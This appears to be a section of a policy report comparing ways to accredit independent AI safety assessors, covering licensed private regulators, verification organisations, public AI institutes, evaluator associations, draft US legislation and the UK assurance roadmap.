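Under some proposals, a government agency becomes the accreditor by licensing private organisations to oversee AI developers. The idea dates from *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020). In Hadfield and Clark's version, the government decides what outcomes it wants, and every developer must hire a licensed private regulator. Developers can choose and switch regulators. The regulator writes detailed rules, builds monitoring tools and may fine its clients.

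These regulators would compete on cost and efficiency, but they are not supposed to compete by being lenient, because any that failed to achieve the outcomes set by the government could lose its licence. Hadfield and Clark hope that the market would attract money and talent into new ways of controlling AI, which governments struggle to develop themselves. The agency would still need enough expertise to judge the results. It would also need several capable regulators in each field, because it would struggle to revoke the licence of the only one.

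The model suits harms that people can count. If a private regulator oversees makers of self-driving cars, officials can compare those cars' accident rates with everyone else's. Nobody can calculate such a rate for a risk that has not yet caused harm. But Hadfield and Clark also suggest that officials attack a regulator's systems to test whether its procedures work. The equivalent for general-purpose AI would be to give verifiers models with planted faults. A licensing agency would therefore need much the same tests as an accreditor.

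Fathom, a philanthropically funded organisation that accepts no corporate donations, describes a voluntary version in *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*. The government sets safety outcomes, licensed independent verification organisations (IVOs) check whether AI systems achieve them, and developers opt in to gain public trust and clearer legal treatment. Elected officials would decide how much risk to accept, and specialists would find out whether a model exceeds it. Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, argues that separating these tasks can "insulate the facts" from the "coercive choices" of politics.

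Scholl considers this insulation fanciful. He notes that vaccines have become political despite the evidence that they are safe. He also doubts that governments would punish bad verifiers severely enough. The accountants of FTX, a failed cryptocurrency exchange, were fined only $745,000, and governments have avoided closing large accounting firms because so few remain. Fathom's version also lacks the fines that Hadfield and Clark would let private regulators impose, so a verifier would have few ways to discipline a developer without losing income. Customers may not push for stricter verification either, since some would be happy with a lenient verifier if other people bore most of the risk.

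Freedman's separation seems useful even if politics intrudes. If the government has published its limit, outsiders can tell whether officials later relaxed it or a verifier misreported a result. But the separation doesn't resolve Scholl's point about competition, because the developer still picks the verifier. Assigning verifiers at random would fix that, though Scholl objects that it would also destroy the competition meant to produce better methods.

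A weighted draw could preserve some of that competition. Suppose three IVOs find 80%, 60% and 40% of the planted faults in a proficiency test. The agency could allocate the year's assessments in proportion to these scores, giving the IVOs 44%, 33% and 22%. An IVO would then win more work by finding more faults, and no developer could reward it for leniency. The method would still favour IVOs that are good at finding known kinds of fault, so the agency might reserve some assessments for those that try new approaches.

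The Great American AI Act, a draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in 2026, would make large frontier developers hire an IVO licensed by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, since renamed). Roll Call reports that the IVO would check the developer twice a year and that CAISI would receive the results. The Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* reports that the pair later introduced a bill with the draft's audit provisions. Because the draft makes audits compulsory, it is closer to Hadfield and Clark's model than to Fathom's.

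### Public AI institutes

The House GAAIA discussion draft would have CAISI, a public AI institute, accredit private verifiers. It would give CAISI $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026). ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* adds that CAISI could use special hiring rules for technical experts, which might make it easier to compete with developers for staff.

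*The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) argues that such institutes should have a larger part in writing standards. They employ technical experts, have the standing of a government body and can bring together people from across the field. These strengths would also help them judge assessors.

The same paper compares three groups of countries that could write standards together. It expects a small group of like-minded countries to respond quickly and have strong expertise, but to have little legitimacy elsewhere. It expects ISO, which has a much wider membership, to have more legitimacy but less expertise and to respond more slowly, since it typically revises a standard only every five years. A group that includes the United States and China falls between the two on speed and legitimacy. If a few allied institutes accredited assessors, other countries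 might therefore hesitate to accept their decisions.

Institutes also have conflicts of interest, such as AISI's funding of METR, and most rely on developers' goodwill for access to models. They are also exposed to politics. Under the draft, for example, the commerce secretary would appoint CAISI's director. Giving the institute a fixed budget and its director a fixed term would help. Another option is to make the institute a technical adviser rather than the accreditor, so that a change of government would not immediately change who is accredited.

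Governments could also test the models themselves, so that developers would no longer choose and pay their assessors. Government testers can use classified information, and funding need not be the obstacle. By Brundage and colleagues' estimate, $100 million a year would pay for up to 100 audits at AAL-2, in principle plenty for the few companies at the frontier. Finding people to do the testing would be much harder. Brundage and colleagues want private auditors partly so that the public doesn't depend entirely on governments' expertise and agility.

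China shows that a state can write concrete tests quickly. A 2024 Chinese technical standard described by Hadfield and Clark requires developers to have a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. In a sample, a model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer. Hadfield and Clark note that nobody knows how these rules affect the quality of AI systems. A model could pass and still be dangerous in ways that the questions don't cover.

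Government testers also need outside checks, because they too make mistakes, as Singapore's institute did in the joint mathematics test. Direct testing by governments makes most sense when it requires secret information, as with tests of knowledge about nuclear weapons. Private assessors could do more of the other testing.

### Associations of evaluators

Evaluators could also accredit one another through an association. They know the methods best and need no new law, so they could probably start sooner than anyone else. CREST already accredits security firms this way, and the AI Evaluator Forum could add outside checks to its AEF-1 standard. In Britain, the government plans to have a group of industry and professional organisations write a code of ethics and a skills framework for people who assess AI. BCS, the professional body for IT, supports the plan.

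However, members of an association would be judging their competitors, and might be lenient with established firms and demanding with newcomers. Admitting outsiders to the panels that make decisions would reduce this problem, but an expelled evaluator could still carry on working. Professional certificates cover individuals rather than firms, so a well-qualified virologist may work for a firm whose contract lets the developer block unfavorable findings.

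The table compares the options, assuming each has reasonable funding. The ratings are judgements, since nobody has tried most of these arrangements for severe AI risks.

| Accreditor or standard-setter | Expertise in AI tests | Speed | Independence | Legal power | Acceptance abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| National accreditor | Low, but can hire | Slow | Depends on assessors' fees | Weak where accreditation is voluntary | Strong |
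| Auditor of auditors | High if it pays well | Slow to create, then faster | Good with a mixed board | Strong once a law creates it | Good if several governments take part |
| Audit standards board | High | Fairly fast | At risk of industry capture | None of its own | Depends on who adopts its standards |
| EU taskforce | High if it can recruit | Medium | Good from industry, weaker from the AI Office | Strong, through the AI Office | Mostly within the EU |
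| Agency that licenses IVOs | Varies | Medium | Exposed to politics | Strong | Weak without agreements |
| Public AI institute | High | Fast | Exposed to politics | Usually weak | Moderate, through the institutes' network |
| Evaluators' association | High | Fastest | Weak | None | Uncertain |

### Is it too early?

Some people think that nobody should accredit AI assessors yet. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (September 2025) came close to this view. It compared three ways to improve the quality of AI assessment: certifying individual professionals, certifying the methods that firms use, and accrediting the firms. It concluded that professional certification had the greatest potential in the near term and that the market was "not yet mature enough" to gain the full benefits of the other two.

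The roadmap called the immediate creation of a regulated professional body "premature", but it did not reject accreditation. Its concerns about accreditation were that AI assurance firms offer such varied services that it would be hard to write requirements for all of them, and that few suitable standards exist. It said the most feasible step for now might be for accredited certifiers to check these firms' management systems. It also warned that certifying methods too early could suggest a consensus among experts that doesn't exist.

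The Business Software Alliance made a stronger case against California's SB 813 before it became law. It argued that legislators should first decide which uses of AI need outside checks and what those checks should cover. It warned that official approval could favour particular methods before anyone knows whether they are the best, and that customers and courts might trust an approved auditor more than its record justified. The Alliance also objected that the bill did not require IVOs to have minimum experience, a record of successful audits, independently validated methods or accreditation under a recognised scheme.

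These are reasonable concerns, but the last requirement would have been hard to meet because no recognised scheme appears to cover tests for severe risks. California would have had to reject every specialist or accept accreditation for something else, such as audits of management systems. The Alliance's members also have an interest in the outcome. The Alliance would rather have companies assess their own risks than submit to outside audits, although one member, OpenAI, supported the California bills, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026).

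Waiting also has a drawback, because the audits will happen anyway. Illinois will require them from January 2028, and developers already choose and hire their own evaluators.

An accreditor could instead start with provisional, narrow scopes, such as one named set of hacking tests for 12 months. This avoids the roadmap's difficulty with varied services, since the requirements need to fit only that set of tests. It also limits the damage if the tests prove poor. In return, the assessor could share its results with whoever is writing the permanent standard. Some customers would still mistake provisional accreditation for full accreditation, so the accreditor should give it a different symbol.

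### Different rules in every state

If every state or country had its own accreditor, even good ones could add to the confusion. In *BSA Calls for Workable Risk Based AI Rules in California*, BSA argued that California's two laws "put the cart before the horse" and would add to fragmentation. SB 813 requires the state to align its criteria with existing frameworks only as far as practicable, so an auditor could qualify in California but not elsewhere.

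Duplicate checks would also take up scarce experts' time. On the staffing estimate given earlier, five states that each examined the same 12 assessors would need about 43 examiners in total, compared with nine if each assessor were examined only once.

The Great American AI Act would deal with this by restricting state laws on frontier AI for three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Many legislators dislike such limits on the states. The Republican Chip Roy called them a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The states acted while Congress was still debating, so blocking their laws without a working federal system could leave developers with less oversight than before.

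States could keep their own laws and still share an accreditor. California and Illinois might set different rules on what an audit must cover but accept the same finding that an assessor can run a certain test. Countries could do the same. CSET has recommended that the G7 discuss an AI equivalent of the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering and has countries review each other's compliance. A similar body could compare how strict national accreditors are with AI assessors.

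### Dividing the work

In a shared arrangement, each body would check what it knows how to judge. In Britain, UKAS could examine an assessor's finances, contracts, complaints procedure and conflicts of interest. AISI could set a test with planted faults, inspect how the assessor contains dangerous experiments and review the files of two past evaluations. The assessor would need a pass from both bodies, and either could suspend the assessor.

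This could begin without a new institution, since both bodies already do related work. A government could also encourage developers to use accredited assessors by buying AI for hospitals or the armed forces only from developers that do. Brundage and colleagues recommend using procurement this way as a middle option between doing nothing and imposing a rule on the whole industry.

If two bodies divide the work this way, each might miss the other's mistakes or assume that the other had checked an issue that concerns both. For example, a contract that lets a developer shorten a test involves both impartiality and technical quality. The two bodies would need a written list of who checks what and a named official responsible for the final decision.

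AISI should also recuse itself when it has a financial tie to the applicant. Another member of the international network, such as Singapore's institute, could examine METR in AISI's place, which would also help with acceptance abroad. Global ACI's members could recognise UKAS's part of the decision under their existing arrangement, but they have no agreement about AISI's part. The institutes would have to negotiate one, perhaps starting with a few tests they have already run together.

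Other countries could divide the work in a similar way. In the United States, ANAB could check impartiality and CAISI could examine technical skill. In the EU, a national accreditor could work with the Scientific Panel, and the AI Office could treat a pass from both as evidence that an evaluator is qualified under the Code of Practice. A separate auditor of auditors would become more worthwhile if a law required developers to use accredited assessors. The new auditor could then take over both parts of the work and the two bodies' test models and records.
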